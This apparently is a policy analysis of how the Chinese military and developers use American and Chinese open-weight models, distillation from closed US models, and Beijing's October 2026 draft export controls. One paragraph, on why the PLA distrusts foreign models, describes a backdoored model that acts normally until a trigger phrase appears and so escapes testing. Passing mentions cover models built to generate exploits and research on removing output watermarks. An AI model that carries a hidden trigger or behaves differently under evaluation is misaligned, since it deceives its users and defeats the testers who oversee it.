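Chinese researchers have continued to download American models, often to compare them with Chinese ones. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including DeepSeek's models and four versions of Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Open weights are especially convenient for this kind of work in China. When DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's closed o1, it had to rely on OpenAI's published scores because o1 was hard to access from the mainland.

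Others fine-tune Llama as one of several candidate models. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models* (November 2025), a study on extracting facts about famous people from Hunan province's history, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and three Chinese models. The researchers described Qwen as the leading family for Chinese and Llama as the leading family for English. A few groups keep using models they already know. For example, a Xiamen University team's 2026 work on communications at sea still included a model descended from the first LLaMA.

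Chinese use of the newer American model families is harder to trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron are all available to Chinese developers who can reach the files. Gemma continued to account for about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face into 2026. Lambert and Brand also found that gpt-oss 120B and Nemotron 3 Super attracted 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for models of that size. These figures are worldwide, so they do not show how much of the demand came from China or what Chinese users did with the models.

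A Chinese company making a product for Chinese customers has little reason to choose a US open model. Qwen comes in similar sizes and handles Chinese well. In August 2026, the Takshashila Institution judged that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed Chinese ones in coding and agent work. A US base model could still suit an English-language product or a foreign customer that refuses Chinese models. Nvidia's datasets have broader appeal because a laboratory can add them to its own model's training data.

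## What Chinese military researchers have used since 2025

Like Chinese developers, the PLA seems to have switched from Llama to Chinese models. In the purchasing notices that foreign researchers have described since early 2025, military units ask mostly for Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Chinese military researchers also collect answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed American models, which they cannot download, and train their own small models on those answers.

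### The PLA takes up DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By June, Recorded Future had judged that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" the company's models early that year. It was less sure how the PLA was using them, and thought intelligence work likely based only on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA purchase notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The PLA's purchasing platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, or 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. But the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects there.

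Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but only one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Developers on Hugging Face preferred Qwen to DeepSeek. The difference may be because developers need models small enough to modify, while military buyers ask for models they have heard of.

A notice can also obscure the use of an American model by giving it a Chinese name. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The only 70B DeepSeek model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, so the laboratory was almost certainly planning to use a version of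 Meta's model. It may also have meant to train the model further, since sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and full fine-tuning of 70 billion weights takes about 1,120 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight.

McFaul and Bresnick have analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related notices from the past three years. In one, from August 2025, a unit requested a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that such documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

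Developers' own accounts are harder to credit. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Human planners would have to assess one scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, and no staff plans a battle that way. Reuters could not verify the claim, or establish whether companies had built all the products it came across. Those products included the P60, an autonomous support vehicle that NORINCO unveiled in February 2025 and said was powered by DeepSeek.

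At least one institution appears to have moved from Llama to DeepSeek. Staff of AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute almost certainly wrote the Llama 2 jamming study of October 2024. Cheung and Lau found that staff of the institute were also among the Chinese defence engineers who published articles in favour of DeepSeek in 2025.

### The November 2026 congressional report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. Their joint report, published on 20 November, also covers the PLA's purchases. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes five of the notices the committees cite.

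| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, for local adaptation | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Comments on a plan to develop software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
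| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computer systems | DeepSeek |

DeepSeek appears in four of the five notices, Qwen in three and each of the other model families in one. Five notices are too few to generalize from, but three of them name more than one family, whereas most of the 2025 tenders Reuters saw mentioned only DeepSeek. A buyer who asks for "DeepSeek or Qwen" regards the two as substitutes and could use one if the other's developer stopped publishing its weights.

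The only evidence of military use of Kimi, from Moonshot AI, and of the models of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is the May document, in which the PLA asked for comments on a project. The PLA had evidently decided that all four model families should work on an isolated military network, but a request for comments comes before a purchase, and nobody has shown that a unit is running Kimi.

The cyber range may not be a new project either. IANS gives the date as 10 July without a year, and quotes the notice's requirement for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. Either the PLA advertised similar ranges twice or the two accounts describe one project at different stages. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

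In an annex, the committees report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed. A sales demonstration or a joint project would fit the evidence equally well.

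The committees have particular reason to worry about Zhipu because the US standards agency NIST has identified its newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. But the bureau could have downloaded Zhipu's model without a visit. If the visits were about the model, the visitors probably wanted something the download doesn't include, such as help in adapting it or access to unpublished work.

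### Why a military buyer prefers a Chinese model

The PLA handles secrets, so it needs a model it can run on its own machines. Both Llama and Qwen can be run this way, so the PLA's preference for Qwen must come from other differences between them.

The simplest is language. A unit that adapts Qwen or DeepSeek can skip the extra training on Chinese text that Llama needed.

A PLA unit can also buy a Chinese model, the machines to run it and maintenance from a single supplier, such as Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology. This private company, which won one of the largest of these PLA contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, and the government has cleared it for classified work. A unit that chose Llama would get no help from Meta, and its contractor would be breaking Meta's terms, whereas DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits military use.

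Fear of tampering is another reason to prefer a domestic model, even if no one has found a hidden fault in a foreign one. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and testers who don't know the phrase may never discover the fault. The PLA cannot rule this out in a US model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China have similarly warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

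Political concerns also favor Chinese models. In 2024, researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, according to Recorded Future. Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. But Chinese models have their own political bias. Recorded Future points out that analysts who rely on models built to conform to Communist Party ideology may produce less objective intelligence, which would hurt commanders in a war.

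Chinese models can still depend on US technology. McFaul and Bresnick stress that DeepSeek and others trained many of their models on American-designed chips, and PLA researchers still want such chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications filed over two years by the National University of Defence Technology and the Seven Sons that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand products raise no national security concern.

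Chinese military writers also have doubts about DeepSeek. According to Cheung and Lau, defence institutes have reported uneven response times, results that are hard to reproduce under network stress, and tests too small to be statistically convincing. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They recommended the "more compact" V3, but found that its reasoning was shallower and its tactical advice sometimes dangerous, such as when it assigned targets too aggressively.

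The advice about size is mistaken. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so both have 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, these take up 671 gigabytes, which is more than any small drone can carry. Another Chinese paper recommends DeepSeek for drones on the grounds that it is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Some of the people who are enthusiastic about DeepSeek in these journals have not looked closely at the model.

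### Training on answers from American models

Distillation lets military researchers benefit from GPT or Claude without sending secrets to either. They ask the American model only about harmless material and train a small model on its answers. They can then use the small model offline on secret material.

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which AsiaOne reprinted as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of them for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters checked those and added about two dozen cases linked to the military. Cheung published a separate account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

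The clearest military case is *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All six researchers belong to PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's missiles and uses unit numbers beginning with 96. The team wanted software that describes in one sentence what a piece of code does, to help programmers maintain code that others wrote. They trained an open-source model on summaries written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model has 350 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The team reports that it is comparable to GPT-3.5 at this task, and by Cheung's account they found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision.

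Reuters reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which does not mention military code. You et al. start from the objection that programmers must send their code to an untrusted outside company, which many organisations cannot accept. Sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated their purpose. It is more likely that the unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise ordinary code and intended the small model for sensitive code. Reuters also calls the small model "domestic", but the abstract describes it only as open source, so it could have been developed outside China.

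The method does not look original. The PLA paper's abstract opens almost exactly like that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame. The PLA team seems to have followed this American study closely, two years later. That is a cheap and sensible way to acquire a useful tool, but it is weak evidence of an advanced programme to extract American technology.

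In the other well-documented case, researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate synthetic training data for a program that sorts text into categories. A researcher with only fifty real posts of some type can ask Claude to write thousands more and train a small classifier on them all. Cheung's note seems to give the wrong title for this project. The article that fits is by Yin Zhaoyu and two co-authors, and it covers classifying text with little data on limited hardware. The researchers propose using the classifier for social media monitoring and content moderation, so the case concerns censorship more than combat. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations of its policies.

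Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. A 2024 paper from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police fits that description. The researchers collected eight responses to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained a model on the reasoning, which they said greatly improved its performance. The two better-known cases fit less well, because a one-sentence summary of code and invented social media posts contain little reasoning.

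Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so these papers mostly describe experiments with the American models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that they show the minimum of what China can do now. That may be right, but researchers also have better alternatives to American models now. Since January 2025 they have been able to download R1, which shows its full reasoning and whose licence allows distillation. A PLA team starting today might well choose a Chinese model as the teacher, so the PLA's use of answers from American models may have fallen since these papers.

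### Distillation without an American language model

In several of the papers that Reuters reviewed, researchers use distillation only to make a model smaller. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defence Technology describes shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone can analyse live video and keep navigating when its communications fail. In a study published in 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Science similarly shrank a target-recognition model and ran it on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

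In this kind of work, researchers can train the small model to imitate a large model of their own. Both projects are much closer to combat than the code summaries or the text classifier, but the published accounts do not show that either used GPT, Claude or any other US language model.

The figure of "more than 80" therefore does not count cases in which American capability reached the Chinese military. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports how many of the papers had an American teacher model. Cheung writes that most of the research on public security seems to distil Chinese models. In one example, engineers at the smart-city institute of the state-owned group CETC compressed a large security model to run inside street cameras. Other papers in Cheung's set study how to attack models or remove hidden markings from their output, and do not build a military tool.

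### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

American officials also accuse the Chinese companies whose models the PLA buys of training them on answers from Claude, GPT and other American systems. If so, a PLA unit that installs Qwen indirectly gets some American capability.

Anthropic has published the most specific figures, which *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists by company. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges (each a request to Claude and its answer) to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures add up to 45.35 million, but SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million. The difference is probably due to rounding. According to Fudan University, Anthropic first accused three laboratories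 of over 16 million exchanges in February 2026, and adding 28.8 million to 16 million gives SCSP's total.

The numbers of exchanges differ so much that the accusation has different implications for different companies. Anthropic dates Alibaba's exchanges to the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June 2026, an average of 640,000 a day. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total 28.8 billion tokens. That is nearly seven times the text DeepSeek used to fine-tune its distilled Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.2% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That would be too little to teach a model language or general knowledge, but it could teach a great deal about writing software or carrying out long tasks, which Anthropic says were among the targets. DeepSeek's exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it assembled for its own distillation project, and could hardly account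 for the quality of its models.

SCSP labels all these figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic is best placed to know because it has the records of its own service, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has sided with Anthropic. On 23 April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it by fraud or against a company's terms. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). According to the Associated Press (2026), the agencies dated the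 activity to "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the Trump administration alleged that the company had built the model by distillation. Moonshot denied this and said its own innovations had driven the work. The Chinese government has responded to each round of US accusations. In April a foreign ministry spokesman called the White House's claims "entirely baseless", according to AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). After the September advisory, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Ministry of Commerce said Washington was politicising distillation, which it called a normal technical and commercial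 matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

In July China's Ministry of Commerce had made the more substantial argument that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain abilities. This counts against the idea that each Chinese release is a copy of the latest American one, because a laboratory cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. It doesn't rule out distillation from the previous American model, or from a new one during the last weeks of the Chinese model's training. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

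Tests of the models themselves provide suggestive evidence at best. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences prompted several Chinese models and got output about who had made them. Qwen-Max's output identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. Both models must have been trained on text that identified an American model as the speaker, but such text is common on the web, and a laboratory can collect it without querying Claude.

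SCSP shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of many benchmarks shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of that period came before the earliest date in the American advisory, and all of it came before the weeks of activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Chinese laboratories may have distilled American models earlier than anyone has documented, but the distillation alleged in the published accusations came too late to explain most of the narrowing. Cheung, who has examined the Chinese literature more closely than most, calls distillation's role problematic but "not decisive".

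A legal remedy looks as doubtful here as it did for Llama. Cheung cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable, because copyright doesn't protect the capabilities that distillation copies, only expression. The scholar proposes a Chinese law that would let domestic developers distil foreign models for a set fee, with or without the foreign companies' consent.

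### What each source gives its user

A PLA unit that wants a model can download an American one, train a small model on answers from a closed American model, or install a Chinese one.

| | US open weights | Answers from a closed US model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has | A complete model | Text for training another model | A complete model |
| Use with secrets offline | Yes | Only through the model trained on the answers | Yes |
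| Range of abilities | Everything the release can do | Mainly the tasks that the answers cover | Everything the release can do |
| Help from a supplier | None from the developer | None | Contractors, and perhaps the developer |
| What the US developer can still stop | Future releases | Further answers | Nothing directly |

Training a model on the answers of closed American models is attractive because the best of them are stronger than anything a unit can download. But the unit's model learns only what the unit's questions cover, and only as much of that as it can absorb. Unit 96941's small model can describe a piece of code in a sentence, but it can't translate a radio message or plan a patrol, which GPT-3.5 could at least attempt. By contrast, a downloaded model comes with abilities that the unit hasn't thought to ask for and can discover later.

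Training on a closed model's answers also requires a model to train. Unit 96941 started from an open-source model, and a larger project would need a larger one, American or Chinese. Open weights and closed models' answers are therefore partly complements.

A Chinese model gives a PLA unit much the same technical freedom as Llama, handles Chinese better, and comes with a contractor to maintain it. If Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are right, future versions of Qwen may have some of Claude's capabilities, which the unit could use without ever querying Claude.

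## What closing the Chinese frontier would mean and how close it is

A PLA unit can install DeepSeek or Qwen because their Chinese developers chose to publish the weights. The developers could stop, or the government could make them stop. Commentators call either one "closing". The term covers several situations, and the PLA would probably keep its access in most of them.

### Who would lose access

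A company that keeps its best model for a paid online service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can still sell a copy to a customer who wants to run it in-house. Chinese contractors already install models on the PLA's isolated networks, so a military unit with a budget would pay for models it now gets free. A small research group like the one behind ChatBIT might be left with only the online service, which is unsuitable for secret material.

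The state can also close models to foreigners by forbidding companies to send weights abroad. Publishing on Hugging Face makes weights available worldwide, so developers would have to switch to a Chinese site that checks who its users are. Such a site could grow out of an existing one, such as Alibaba's ModelScope or AtomGit, which has more than 11 million registered users. But the first LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta released it to approved users. Beijing could deter some leaks by punishing leakers far more severely than Meta could, but if thousands of Chinese engineers can download a model, one of them will probably pass it on. To prevent that, Beijing would have to restrict downloads inside China too.

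The models would then be closed within China. The developer would share the weights only with customers that the state approved, presumably including parts of the PLA and the largest state firms. Start-ups and universities would have to use an online service, if the developer offered one.

| | Best model kept for a paid service | Closed to foreigners | Closed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Weights | Weights |
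| PLA | Weights if it buys a copy | Weights | Weights for approved units |
| State firms | Weights if they buy a copy | Weights | Weights for approved firms |
| Chinese start-ups and universities | Online service | Weights, perhaps after an identity check | Online service at most |
| Foreigners | Online service | Online service, if the state allows it | Online service, if the state allows it |

The PLA's row covers groups with very different levels of influence. A cyber bureau whose officers visit Zhipu's headquarters could probably get almost any Chinese model. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science who want to try an idea with a civilian professor have much less influence, and it was people like them who experimented with Llama. If Chinese developers closed their models, these researchers might be treated like any other academics.

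Models that companies have already published would stay available under all three arrangements, but they would age, as Llama 3.1 405B did.

### What Chinese companies publish and what they keep

Chinese companies published very strong models throughout 2026. DeepSeek put the full weights of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Users praised it as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday programming.

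Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its training software. Xinhua called it the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It can interpret images and take in a million tokens at a time. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price for API access. It also let developers download and adapt the model for internal research or for products they sell to end users.

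Few of these groups can run Kimi K3 themselves, however. Even at 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires eighteen Nvidia H100s before counting working memory. At 8 bits it would need thirty-five, whereas LLaMA-13B fitted on one. A large company or a well-funded military laboratory can find that many chips, but most university groups can't, so they already use Kimi K3 much as they would use a closed model, by paying someone else to run it. If Chinese developers closed their largest models, these groups would therefore lose less than the table suggests, and less than they would if the smaller models were closed.

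Some large Chinese models are already closed. The main example in Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, is Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025 but kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. In September 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own services. But in July 2026 it promised to publish the weights of a later flagship, Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and by October Rong was referring to an open-source version of Qwen3.8-Max.

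Outsiders can't tell whether the published models are the best these companies have. Webster (2026) rightly hedges in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writing that China "apparently shares its best with everyone". Moonshot may keep a better model on its own servers, as Meta does with Muse Wonder.

### The October 2026 draft, clause by clause

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its first export controls aimed at the most advanced large models. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) had reported in July that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The proposal would amend China's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, which translated the July 2025 edition, the catalogue has a list of prohibited technologies and a longer list of restricted ones. Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances.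 Exporters may send restricted technologies abroad only after a review, which is governed by other regulations.

Announcement No. 48 (2026), from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. It groups the AI technologies under large models, agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. An annex contains the technical details. The main AI items, as described by Rong, by The Next Web's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) and by Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), are these:

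| Technology | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Large models above a threshold of computing, size or rank | Restricted |
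| Agents above set levels of performance | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

The terms "core data" and "important data" come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests, and important data is the next level down. A language model that a defence institute had trained on military secrets would presumably be in the prohibited group if the institute offered it as a service. The rule should matter much less for Kimi or DeepSeek if their developers trained them mostly on ordinary text and code, which foreigners cannot check.

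A large model is restricted if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its ability is at a "globally leading level". A note in the annex defines that level as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The computing threshold is high. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15 trillion tokens, that gives

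6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

or a little over a third of the limit. Many of the largest new models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, which keeps the figure down.

The rank condition matters more because it applies to the best models however efficiently a company trained them. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below 2 trillion parameters, but Rong places it in the top ten. A model can drop out of the top ten within months, though, so a developer with a smaller model could avoid this condition by waiting. People could easily disagree about which evaluations are "mainstream", and a government could use that ambiguity to hold back a particular model.

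An agent is restricted if it can, for example, break a task into at least 20 steps, work with at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 outside tools, with a minimum success rate in each case. Rong expects this to affect the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer them abroad or install them on customers' machines there. The separate ban on defence agents would keep the most specialised military software in China but would not limit what the PLA can buy.

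**Technology already published.** The announcement leaves out anything that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means.

In answers published the same day, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that companies may offer foreigners restricted models through APIs, apps, websites and subscription software, or small versions that run on a user's own device. Neither counts as exporting technology. But a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad is exporting it and will need a licence, which can be automatic if the servers belong to the company's own overseas cloud.

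The spokesperson also listed open-source release among the cases that qualify for automatic licences, so that a company can "basically" export as soon as it reports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same reading, that models already open are outside the rules and future open releases can get an automatic licence. This is more generous than many of the headlines implied, but future releases still need permission. The ministries could stop companies from publishing their largest models abroad just by removing open-source release from the list of automatic cases.

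Even if the ministries refused every export licence, the rules alone would not stop a company from giving weights to users in China. Beijing could also keep supplying friendly governments after cutting off others. The spokesperson promised extra help for exports that members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work, and Xinhua reported that 29 countries had signed the organization's founding agreement.

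### What the rules would mean for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold by 800 billion and ranked in the top ten in July. It may well be below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. If it used about 5% of its parameters (144 billion) for each token, as Meta's Muse Spark Open does, Moonshot would have needed some 116 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, nearly eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. But meeting one condition is enough, so an unpublished model of this size would be restricted.

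Moonshot published the weights eleven weeks before the draft, though, so the rules don't cover the version people have downloaded. Rong reaches the same conclusion about V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot can also keep selling Kimi K3 to foreigners through its API.

The rules would apply to a successor model, such as a hypothetical Kimi K4 from Moonshot with 4 trillion parameters. Moonshot would need a licence to publish the weights, which the ministries have said will be automatic. It would also need a licence to install a copy of unpublished weights on the servers of a bank in Singapore, which the ministries could refuse. It would not need an export licence to install a copy for a PLA unit in Anhui, because nothing would leave the country.

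Baidu, by contrast, has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so the exclusion for published technology doesn't cover it, as Rong points out. Baidu would need a licence to install it for a customer abroad. The draft therefore treats a company that publishes a large model more leniently than one that sells private copies to foreign customers.

Rong thinks the government had that kind of deal in mind and links the draft to Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Beijing forbade the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The draft's emphasis on changes of ownership supports Rong's explanation.

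### Registration since October

The draft catalogue is not yet law, but since the day it appeared, companies have had to register exports of listed technologies in advance, as well as exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or if a foreigner becomes its owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

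The registration form fits an ordinary sale better than an open release. It has fields for the technology's recipient, the recipient's country, the intended use and the price. A company that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them, and charges nothing.

At least one company has completed registration anyway. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, according to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The only source for DeepSeek's registration is Yuyuan Tantian's announcement, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters.

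The announcement describes registration as a report that the exporter files, and Token Runner points out that it is not a licence, although the account's wording makes it sound like an approval. The Economic Times' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that foreigners could use DeepSeek's models long before this. Still, two leading developers apparently completed the procedure within a week, and the state's media presented that as good news, which a government preparing to stop open releases would have had little reason to do.

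Public comments closed on 15 November. In early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue, so the registration rule remained in force and the promised automatic licences had not taken effect. The ministries may still change the draft. Two lawyers at Beijing Dacheng who took part in the consultations said the ministries had changed some of the AI items before publishing it, and told Yuyuan Tantian that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. In the final text, the treatment of open-source releases will matter more than small changes to the thresholds.

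### What Beijing intends

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster disagrees with observers who concluded from this that China had settled on open weights whatever the risk. Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about openness also comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

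The releases are better evidence than the speech. The government can stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. His inference is convincing for those three models, but officials might judge a more dangerous one differently.

Shen quotes Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, who says that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Webster also thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead China to restrict releases. He takes fears of political revolt less seriously, because the authorities check identities online and watch the platforms that reach large audiences, and because Chinese models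 have some political discipline trained into them.

The cyber argument has already been partly tested. In July a US–UK assessment still rated leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. By September, Zhipu's newest model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in an American developer's test. A month later the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code but offered automatic licences for open-source releases. Officials had therefore seen at least some evidence of the danger that Witzke described and still did not propose to end open releases. But they may have drafted most of the text before September, and a serious attack on a Chinese bank or power grid would be harder to ignore than a developer's test.

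The official explanations support more than one reading. The Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, and said that most AI technology could still leave China freely. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. That reasoning could justify withholding any model that is ahead of foreign ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, also put the draft in the context of competition with Washington. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Hers is the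 best short description of the draft, because the government would be requiring permission for something it currently intends to allow.

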